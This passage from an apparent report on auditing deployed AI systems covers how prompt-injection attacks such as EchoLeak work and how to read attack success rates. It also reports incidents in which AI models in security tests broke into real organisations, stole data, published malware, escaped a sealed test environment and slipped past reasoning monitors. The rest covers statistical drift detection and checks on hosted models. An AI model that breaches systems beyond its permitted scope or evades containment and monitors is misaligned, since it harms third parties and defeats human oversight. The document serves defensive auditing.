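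Everyone else has to rely on indirect evidence, with legal advice even for that:

- Auditors can check whether the developer screened its training images against databases of known abuse material, which specialists maintain as digital fingerprints.
- They can test the age filter on ordinary, lawful photographs and the nudity filter on lawful images of adults.
- They can inspect the filter that screens written requests, with the image generator disconnected.
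- They can review counts of blocked requests and of reports to the authorities, without opening the images.

Good results on separate parts don't prove that the whole system works. Suppose the age filter recognises 95% of children and the nudity filter recognises 98% of sexual images. If the system blocks an image only when both filters flag it, and their errors are independent, it stops about 93% of sexual images of children and lets about 7% through. Blocking all nudity would not depend on the age filter, but it would also stop lawful images of adults. These limits make the EU's new ban hard to audit, because it depends partly on whether abuse material is a "reproducible" outcome, and most auditors cannot lawfully try to reproduce it.

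### How outsiders estimated the scale of the Grok incident

Outsiders can sometimes measure a failure from images that users have published. At the end of December 2025, the social network X made it easy to edit pictures with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and users began asking it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

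The campaign group analysed a sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million with the help of AI, according to figures in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised and 101 (about 0.5%) as sexualised images of people who were probably children. Multiplying each share by the total gives the published estimates.

If the sample was random, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of images showing children is 0.42% to 0.61%, or about 19,000 to 28,000 images. The estimate for all sexualised images, 2.97 to 3.03 million, is much more precise relative to its size because it is based on nearly 13,000 images rather than 101.

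These margins cover only sampling error. Classification errors could matter more because images of children were so rare in the sample. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other images, it would add about 20 to the count, a fifth of the 101. Missed images would make the estimate too low. The remaining error depends on how carefully people checked the AI's decisions, and people also find it hard to judge whether someone in a picture is 17 or 19. "Sexualised" is also a broader term than illegal abuse material, so the estimate of 23,000 is not a count of crimes.

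Other estimates differ by far more than the margin of error because they use different definitions. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women; it did not count images of men or children. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined over 20,000 images and found that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, as classified by a Google model. That is four times the 0.5% in the other sample, but it includes 18-year-olds and images that were not sexualised.

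A sample can also show how well a company removes harmful images. According to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*, 29 of the 101 images of children were still publicly accessible on 15 January. Scaling this up in the same way suggests that about 6,700 were still online, with a range of roughly 4,700 to 9,600.

These estimates cover only what users posted on X. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found people had also used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. Outsiders could not sample the app's private output, so only xAI, or an authority with access to its records, could estimate the total.

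X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Eight months later, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content (Hutchinson, 2026, *X continues to host CSAM content*).

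## Measuring cyber-resilience

Users got Grok to undress strangers in images simply by asking. Other attackers use a system to harm its users or its operator, sometimes without opening an account. To judge how well a system withstands these attacks, an auditor has to measure how often they succeed, how much damage they do, and how quickly the operator notices and fixes the fault.

### What attackers target

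An attacker can go after the model, the data and tools connected to it, or the ordinary software around them.

Prompt injection attacks a model by hiding hostile instructions in material it reads, such as an email or a web page. It works because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the outside material as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. As Anthropic points out in its September 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model's tests) for Claude Fable 5.1, one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every assistant that summarises it.

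The data and tools connected to an AI system determine what a successful prompt injection can do. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. An assistant that lacks any one of these can't leak data in this way. An auditor can check for all three from a list of permissions before running any attacks.

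The ordinary software includes databases, login pages and rented servers. A weak administrator password can expose every stored conversation, even if the model resists prompt injection well. Rao and colleagues note that deployed systems have a large attack surface because they contain many components and because models and users vary. Conventional security testers already know how to examine most of the ordinary software, so the auditor's main job is to confirm that someone has tested it recently.

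### Six measures of resilience

| Measure | Definition | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that achieve their goal, for a stated attacker and number of tries | Staged attacks on test accounts |
| Damage after success | What an attacker could read, change or send once an attack works | Permission lists; staged attacks on invented records |
| Time to detect | From the start of an attack until the operator notices | Unannounced staged attacks; incident records |
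| Time to contain | From detection until the attacker can do no more harm | Drills; incident records |
| Time to repair | From detection or an outside report until the fix protects every user | Change history |
| Recurrence | Share of repaired flaws that attackers can exploit again, in the same or an altered form | Old attacks and variants, repeated after each update |

The success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the system. A report should therefore state what the attacker knew about the system, whether they could see its replies, which tools they had and how many times they could try.

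Attacks that succeed equally often can do very different amounts of damage. If two assistants each obey one injected instruction in 100, the one that can only read a calendar is much less dangerous than the one that can read a whole company's files and send email. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, therefore scores whether attackers achieve serious goals such as stealing data or manipulating a system without authorisation. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, though the company has a commercial interest in alarming results.

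The three times matter because damage can grow by the hour. Suppose an attacker copies 500 customer records an hour, and the operator takes six hours to notice and two more to shut off access. The attacker gets 4,000 records. Noticing after one hour would have cut that to 1,500.

Average detection times can hide the worst failures, because they leave out attacks that nobody notices. Suppose an auditor stages 20 attacks without warning, and the operator's staff notice 12 of them, after two hours on average. The operator could truthfully report an average detection time of two hours, but readers also need to know that staff missed 40% of the attacks. The auditor should also record exact times, because legal reporting deadlines, such as those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, can run from the moment a company becomes aware of a problem.

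### Why one attempt misleads

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). At 0.1% per attempt, reaching 63% takes 1,000 attempts, which is little obstacle to someone who can send emails automatically.

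Real attack attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a computer through the screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% after eight attempts. The measured rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with the safeguards.

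The likely reason is that some targets are easy to break and others are nearly impossible. In the extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could mean that one target in 100 always breaks and the others never do, so 100 attempts on each would still break only 1% of them. If an attacker keeps trying in the same way, the share of targets broken after 100 attempts is between 1% and 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better. The auditor should therefore measure success after, say, one, ten and 100 attempts instead of calculating it from a single-attempt rate.

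### Prompt injection results from 2026

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures, and the table shows its September 2026 results for Fable 5.1. A scenario is a task in which the model encounters an attacker's instructions. The defences are detectors that inspect incoming material before the model acts on it. The browser test also uses a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

| Test | Tries per scenario | Success without these defences | Success with them |
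|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.3% of tries; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.1% of tries; 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.9% of tries; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.8% of tries; 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through the screen | 200 | 0.07% of tries; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of tries; 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 2.6% of tries; 10 of 110 scenarios | None |

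The attack success rate for the same model ranges from zero to 57%, so a single figure is almost useless without its test conditions. The two coding tests used the same 40 scenarios and differed mainly in the attacker. The stronger attacker was an automated program that the security company Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. With the defences on, the stronger attacker succeeded in 13% of its attempts but at least once in 90% of the scenarios.

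The coding figures probably overstate the risk to an ordinary user. Gray Swan trained its attackers on the same scenarios it used in the test, while real attackers seldom know their target that well and risk detection with each attempt. The browser result could understate the risk, because the testers developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to Fable 5.1. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as 2.7% by the rule of three.

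Auditors should test the deployed system and not only the model. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, the system sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, this happened with about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard against hacking had apparently made another kind of attack easier, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the filter may have sent the more dangerous requests to Opus 4.8. Even so, a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed all the successful attacks.

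Gray Swan runs a benchmark for comparing different developers' models, which it built with the UK's AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several AI companies. It uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions, across 37 scenarios. According to Anthropic's system card, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. The Claude models ran without injection-specific defences, but other companies' public services may have included them.

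Scores from different editions of the benchmark aren't comparable. In July, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5. In September the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%, but Anthropic's report had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. An operator that charted the two scores together would see a decline in security that may not have happened.

OpenAI's results are harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of attacks hidden in outside content. If the 97.13% figure describes single, independent attempts, an attacker with ten tries would succeed about 25% of the time. If it already allows for many tries, the model is much more secure.

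Readers should also read beyond the summary of a system card. Researchers quoted by Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, found that the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 put a reassuring headline above its disclosure of weaker protection against prompt injection. Results also go out of date quickly. Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so an auditor of a product that now uses Fable 5.2 needs new figures.

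### Counting the legitimate tasks that still work

An assistant that refuses to open any email is immune to injection by email but useless for managing an inbox. An auditor should therefore report both the attack success rate and the share of legitimate tasks the system completes, measured with the same settings. Anthropic's tables of injection results don't include the share of legitimate tasks completed.

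Suppose a mild filter lets ten attacks in 1,000 succeed and the assistant completes 92% of legitimate tasks. A strict filter cuts successful attacks to five in 1,000 but also cuts completed tasks to 78%. If one task in 10,000 contains an attack, then over 10 million tasks the strict filter prevents five more successful attacks but leaves about 1.4 million more legitimate tasks unfinished. That might be worthwhile if each attack could empty a company's bank account. If the assistant only drafts replies, users would probably switch the filter off.

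A filter's false alarms add up over a long task, as they do over a teenager's many messages, so the auditor should measure them over whole tasks of realistic length as well as on single documents.

The test should also include legitimate tasks that contain an attack. Ideally, the assistant ignores the hidden instruction and finishes the user's task. If it stops work whenever it sees something suspicious, an attacker can disable it by sending one email a day. Those stoppages should not be counted as successful defences, because they keep the user from getting anything done.

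### EchoLeak: a flaw that took months to repair

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security reported a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a user's emails and files. An outsider could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak private information without the user clicking on anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the flaw exposed potentially sensitive information from the user's connected Microsoft 365 services and had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in a real attack.

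The repair took nearly five months, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*. Microsoft first tried to block the attack's routes across the affected apps, but this failed, partly because the AI behaved unpredictably. The company reportedly had a fix ready by April, but delayed it after finding further vulnerabilities in May. Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss said the repair time was on the "very high side of something like this". Information Security Buzz dates the repair on Microsoft's servers to May, and Willison had reported by 11 June that the fix was in place.

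Microsoft's delay is partly understandable, because releasing the April fix alone would have left the related flaws open and might have pointed attackers towards them. But customers were exposed to a critical vulnerability in the meantime, and most could not have known about it.

An audit could have measured several things that these dates leave out:

- **Detection.** Outsiders found the flaw, so the auditor would ask when it first became exploitable and why Microsoft's own tests had missed it.
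- **Containment.** Since the early blocks failed, customers apparently had no reliable protection until the repair. An auditor could ask whether Microsoft considered temporarily stopping Copilot from reading email from outside the company, and how much useful work this would have prevented.
- **Exploitation.** The claim that nobody used the flaw is only as good as the logs behind it. The auditor could repeat the attack in a test company full of invented documents and see whether the logs reveal it. If they don't, an absence of known attacks is weak evidence.
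- **Recurrence.** The discoveries in May suggest that the original attack had close relatives. After the repair, the auditor would try the original and many variants. If 300 independent variants all failed, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such variants still worked.

Customers could check little of this themselves. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft told them they did not need to do anything, because it had applied the fix on its own side. This got the fix to everyone quickly, but customers had to rely on Microsoft or an auditor to confirm that it worked.

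### When a security test reaches real systems

A security test can itself cause a breach. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed the four incidents mentioned earlier, in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during exercises that should have been simulations. The models were meant to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left a connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search.

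In the incident Anthropic considered most serious in July, a model obtained passwords and several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

The measures used for operators also apply to testers. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had identified three incidents by 24 July and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. Detection was much slower than this response. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found a fourth in August that dated from January. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions either.

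Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment. It withdrew that explanation in September after concluding that the models tended to misread evidence that the internet was real and were reckless in pursuing their task. One model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real target, but it usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points in the same transcript, so testers can't count on a model to stop itself.

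Some automated monitors were unreliable too. One type, which read the models' reasoning after the event, would have missed the malicious software incident because that reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block actions before they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in the company's tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside testers that cover most of the checks below. Making one named person responsible is a sensible addition because the fault arose from a misunderstanding between two companies.

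| Check before and during a test | What went wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Verified isolation: before every run, try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and confirm that it fails | Neither company knew that the connection was open |
| Limited permissions: list the permitted targets and actions, use invented data, and keep real passwords out of reach | The prompts did not say which systems were off limits |
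| A solvable task: confirm that the model can succeed within those limits | Some models looked elsewhere when they couldn't reach the intended target |
| A stop procedure: have a live monitor end the run and alert a person if the model goes out of bounds, and rehearse this beforehand | Runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours without anyone stopping them |
| A named person responsible: this person approves the isolation, can halt the test at any time and knows whom to notify | Each company misunderstood the other's arrangements |

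Anthropic advises testers to tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the model turns out to have access, the first sentence still applies, but the second may lead it to conclude that whatever it has reached is part of the simulation.

Isolating a model during a test isn't always enough, or even possible. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. In a separate test that month, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026), the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Checking for an open connection would not have prevented this, so a test with internet access depends heavily on clear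 limits and a monitor that can stop the run.

An auditor of a public chatbot faces a similar difficulty, because the test has to be run on the live system. The auditor can still use accounts that contain only invented data and give each staged attack a harmless goal, such as making the chatbot add a particular word to its reply. Any message the chatbot sends should go to an address the auditor controls. The written permission that protects the auditor should also name someone at the operator who can stop the test at night or on a weekend.

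### Penetration tests, bug bounties and automated attacks

Operators can arrange for people or programs to attack their systems in three main ways.

| | Scheduled penetration test | Standing bug bounty | Continuous automated testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Hired specialists, for a few days or weeks | Any outsider, for a reward per valid flaw | Programs, daily or after each update |
| Main strength | Combines weaknesses in the model, its tools and the ordinary software | Draws on many people's ideas all year | Quickly notices when an old attack works again |
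| Main weakness | Covers one version for a short time | Reveals little about how often attacks fail | Tends to miss attacks unlike those it knows |
| Resilience measures it suits | Success rate for a stated budget; damage; detection and containment | Time to repair after a report | Success rate over time; recurrence |

A bug bounty can't provide an attack success rate, because the operator doesn't know how many attempts failed. Ten valid reports in a year could come from 100 attempts or 100,000. A year without reports might mean that the system is secure, that the reward is too low or that researchers fear legal trouble. But EchoLeak shows the value of making it easy for outsiders to report what they find.

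Bounties and penetration tests both need a written definition of a successful attack. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 after extensive testing by people who tried to break it. Soon afterwards, an outsider claimed to have bypassed its restrictions with a prompt. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, the usual term for getting a model to break its own rules (SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Such disputes are easier to settle if a bounty's rules specify in advance which output counts and who will judge it.

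Automated testing is easy to repeat but can create false confidence. Developers can train a model to resist a fixed list of known attacks but leave it vulnerable to new ones. Adaptive attack programs, which change their approach when an attack fails, are a better test, but they also go out of date. For example, an operator that kept using the earlier of Gray Swan's two coding attackers would see a steady, fairly low attack success rate.

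For an assistant that can read private data and send messages, an operator should use automated tests, attacks by specialists and a bounty for reporting flaws. Specialists could attack the whole system once a year and after major changes, sometimes without warning the operator's security staff. The bounty could run all year, with a published deadline for replying to reports. Whenever a specialist or a bounty report reveals a flaw, the operator should add the attack that exposed it and several variants to the automated tests, and keep them there after fixing the flaw.

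## Detecting that a system has changed

An operator that repeats old attacks after every update, or grades a sample of answers each week, can track failure rates over time. These rates vary even when the system has not changed, because models answer partly at random and graders make mistakes. The operator needs to tell a real change from this noise, preferably within days, and then find the cause. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift as an unsolved problem in monitoring, and how often to check as an open question.

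### The procedure

1. Record what produced each reply: the model identifier, system prompt, filters, memory and reasoning settings, the route (app or programming interface), the date and the grader's version.
2. Keep two sets of probes, one that stays fixed and one with new questions each month.
3. Run both sets on a schedule and after every known update.
4. Compare the results with earlier ones, by topic as well as overall, using a test that allows for repeated checks.
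5. If they differ, look for the cause by changing one thing at a time.

The date of a test matters even if the model's identifier stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model's behaviour drifted under an identifier that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, but in all runs when the researchers later tried to recreate that set-up. They recommend recording the identifier, the dates and "behavioral anchors", which could be saved replies to standard prompts.

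Reasoning settings can hide a change in a model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to unrelated questions looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. This was a deliberate experiment on small models, but operators often shorten reasoning to save money, so they should run their probes at every setting they use.

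Kaplan also recommends a null test, which compares two sets of replies from the same version. Any difference between them is noise, so a later difference of the same size is weak evidence that the system has changed. An operator can then check that its probes are sensitive enough by planting a known fault in a private copy of the system, such as by deleting the instruction about crisis referrals. Results by topic are essential because an overall score can miss a change. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not move, although two had clearly shifted.

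Finding the cause can take longer than noticing the change. In the Claude Code case, each fault affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline. An internal experiment and an unrelated display change also hid the memory bug from Anthropic's engineers, who needed over a week to confirm it. A good first step in finding the cause is to run the same probes through the app and the programming interface. If only the app's results have worsened, the fault probably lies in the layers around the model.

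### Why an operator needs both fixed and refreshed probes

Fixed probes make small changes easier to see because the operator can compare each question's results before and after an update. Suppose 500 probes produce 25 failures before an update and 40 after it. If the questions were different each time, the rise of three percentage points could be chance, since the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. Now suppose the questions were the same, and 20 failed both times, five failed only before the update and 20 failed only after it. If the update had no effect, switches in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to five would occur about 0.4% of the time.

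But fixed probes become outdated, so a chatbot can keep a perfect score on last year's questions even if it would fail a current set. The correct answer to "Who is the Pope?" changed in 2025, for example, and attackers abandon methods that no longer work.

Fixed probes can also leak. Published probes may end up in a model's training data, a supplier may train on messages from test accounts, and the operator's engineers may fix only the exact failures on the list. The score then rises even though the chatbot is no better at handling similar questions. People gamed fixed tests long before chatbots existed. Vadlamani and colleagues mention a 1990s dispute between Pendragon and Sun Microsystems over the CaffeineMark benchmark. To check for leaks, a tester can reword the probes. If the chatbot passes 98% of the originals but only 90% of the reworded versions, the original score is no longer trustworthy.

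Refreshed probes avoid both problems but make comparison harder. If failures rise from 4% in May to 7% in June, the chatbot may have got worse, or the testers may have written harder questions. An operator that still has May's version can run June's questions on it. Otherwise, it can write a large pool of questions at once and draw each month's set from the pool at random, so that the sets differ in difficulty only by chance. Each set of probes helps to interpret the other:

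| Fixed set | Refreshed set | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | The system changed | Versions, settings and servers |
| Same | Worse | Harder questions, a new kind of use or attack, or tuning to the fixed set | New questions on an old version; reworded fixed probes |
| Worse | Same | Outdated answer key, or a fault in a topic that only the fixed set covers well | Failed replies, topic by topic |
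| Better | Same | Leaked probes | Reworded fixed probes |

A sensible routine is to replace about a tenth of the fixed set every three months and run the old and new probes side by side once, so that the chart can continue. The operator should also keep some probes sealed and use them only once a year.

### How repeated tests produce false alarms

Many analysts call a change real if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. This threshold works for a single test, but over twelve independent monthly tests the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% (1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>). An operator that tests ten topics separately each month runs 120 tests a year and can expect about six false alarms. After investigating a few of these, staff may ignore a real change.

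The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the twelve monthly tests then has to meet a 0.42% level, which brings the yearly risk back to just under 5%. However, the operator has to decide in advance how many tests to run. Each test also ignores the previous months, so a small fault could persist for half a year without causing an alarm.

### CUSUM: a running total of excess failures

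The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses over time. Suppose an operator runs 100 new probes a day, accepts five failures and wants to notice a rise to nine. Each day it adds the number of failures to a running total and subtracts seven, the midpoint between five and nine. If the total would fall below zero, the operator resets it to zero, because otherwise a long run of good days would offset later failures. The alarm sounds when the total reaches eight.

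| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 4 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 (alarm) |

No single day looks alarming, because even at a true failure rate of 5%, ten or more failures occur on about one day in 35. The evidence of a change comes from several poor days close together.

With these settings, a system whose failure rate stays at 5% causes a false alarm about once in two and a half years, while a rise to 9% causes an alarm after four or five days on average. An operator who instead reacted only to days with 13 or more failures would take about nine days to notice the same rise and would have slightly more false alarms. CUSUM works best when the rise is roughly the size the operator planned for, and it needs an accurate figure for the normal failure rate. It will also raise a false alarm if it runs for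 long enough.

### A test that stays valid however often it is checked

Another method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. For an allowed failure rate of 5%, the operator starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 2.9 after each failure and by 0.9 after each pass, and raises the alarm if the score reaches 20. Three failures in a row at the start would trigger the alarm (2.9<sup>3</sup> is about 24), as would four failures within the first fifteen tests.

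The method works like a bet against the claim that the system fails no more than 5% of the time. A gambler starts with £1. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. If more than one such gambler in 20 reached £20 and stopped there, the gamblers' average holding would exceed £1, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the operator checks the score after every probe for ten years.

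If the true failure rate is 15%, the logarithm of the score grows by about 0.07 per test on average (0.15 × ln 2.9 + 0.85 × ln 0.9). It must grow by ln 20, or about 3.0, for the score to reach 20 and raise an alarm, which takes roughly 43 tests.

With these multipliers, the score tends to shrink unless the true rate is above about 9%, so the test would probably miss a rise from 5% to 8%. Multipliers of 1.475 and 0.975 are also fair at 5% and would detect a rate of 8% in about 380 tests, but they would need about 81 to detect 15%. The operator has to decide which rise matters most before seeing the results.

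A long period of good performance also delays the alarm, because the score falls. After 100 tests at a true rate of 5%, the score is typically about 0.01, and a later jump to 15% would take about 110 tests to detect. The operator could instead reset the score to 1 every month and raise the alarm at 240 rather than 20. The risk of a false alarm would then be at most 1 in 240 each month, which keeps the yearly risk within 5%. A jump to 15% at the start of a month would take about 78 tests to detect.

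The 5% guarantee holds only if the allowed rate covers all the failures that the grader records, including its mistakes, and each new probe has at most a 5% chance of failing, whatever happened before. Fixed probes break the second condition, because a question that failed yesterday will probably fail again today and multiply the score by 2.9 again for the same fault. The operator should draw fresh probes at random from the situations in the requirement.

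A change in who uses the system can also trigger an alarm. As in the earlier example of a hospital with more older patients, the overall failure rate can rise even though the rate within each group stays the same. The alarm would reflect a real increase in the failures users experience, but it would not be evidence that the system had changed.

*WATCH* (2025) extends this kind of betting test to shifting inputs, using weighted-conformal test martingales. An ordinary conformal test ranks how unusual each new case is among earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and the test bets against that pattern. The weighted version gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current mix of inputs, so an expected shift in users need not cause an alarm. Its reliability depends on the weights, and no weighting can help if the new users are unlike anyone in the earlier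 data.

### ChatGPT in 2023: a changed habit that looked like lost ability

In mid-2023 many users suspected that GPT-4, then the most capable model in ChatGPT, had become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared its March and June versions and seemed to confirm this. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

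All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study, repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. The critics argued that GPT-4's usual guess had changed, and that neither version could tell whether a number was prime.

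Chen and colleagues then revised their study to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, about chance level. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. The critics left out every composite with a factor below 30, whereas more than four in five composites in the revised study's range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could apparently recognise many of these easy cases as composite.

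The June version had also stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. The critique distinguishes capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does when given a particular prompt. Users experience the behaviour, so the drop was real for anyone who relied on that prompt. The distinction matters more when fixing the problem, because a new prompt may restore the old behaviour only if the model still has the capability.

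An auditor can avoid the original mistake by including questions with every possible answer and reporting the errors for each answer separately. Deciding what counts as a pass needs similar care. The study also found that GPT-4's code had become less likely to run, but the critique points out that the June version had added text around the code and that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. The extra text breaks software that runs replies automatically but hardly matters to a programmer who reads them.

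### Do hosted copies match the original model?

Anyone can download an open model, but many customers pay a hosting company to run it. To save money, the host might quantize the model without telling its customers, which means storing the model's numbers at lower precision. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to check for such changes without access to the host's systems.

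The tester sends 20 to 25 prompts, about ten times each, to both the host and a trusted copy of the model. A program then measures how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which they match. If the host runs the same model, its replies should resemble the trusted copy's as closely as replies from the same source resemble each other. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the tester can mix all the replies, split them at random into two groups, and repeat this many times. If the random groups almost never differ as much as the original two, the models or their settings are probably different.

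In simulations, the median chance of detecting a distortion was 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the Llama models that Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the hosts that passed, but the researchers say they did not share the results with any host before publication.

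A difference does not necessarily mean worse answers. On coding problems, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. A changed model can also pass the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that for smaller models, the test usually detected quantization only about 5% of the time, roughly as often as such a test flags an unchanged model, and that differences in the software running a model could produce false results.

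*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a different method, which needs only one reply per prompt from the host. The tester generates typically 100 replies on a local copy and ranks the host's reply among them by probability. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the ranks should spread evenly if the models match. To check a host against the original model, both methods need a trusted copy, which customers of a closed model don't have. Those customers can still use Gao and colleagues' method to compare a service's current replies with its earlier ones.

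Later research made continuous checks much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. Two hosts replied to questions about earlier suspected changes but declined to give details, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the suspected changes were real. Only 23% of the services they could reach on a large marketplace supply these probabilities.

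Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoided this limitation in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by using prompts for which two possible next words are almost tied. A slight change to the model can break the tie, so one of the two words stops appearing. Over 23 days they found eight lasting changes among 53 services. One matched Together AI's public change log, which showed that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per service per year.

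Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, combined a fixed set of prompts with a test related to the betting test. In their trials, the system detected quantization or a new model version at the next hourly check, but it needed 18 checks to detect a small change in the randomness of the replies. When it flagged a service from the host Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

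These methods detect changes well but can't show whether a change harms anyone. An operator can run them every hour and start its full set of probes when one raises an alarm. A host that wanted to hide changes could learn to recognise a message like "x" and keep the reply to it constant, so an auditor should vary the prompts and occasionally run the full set even when there is no alarm.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed three faults in 2025

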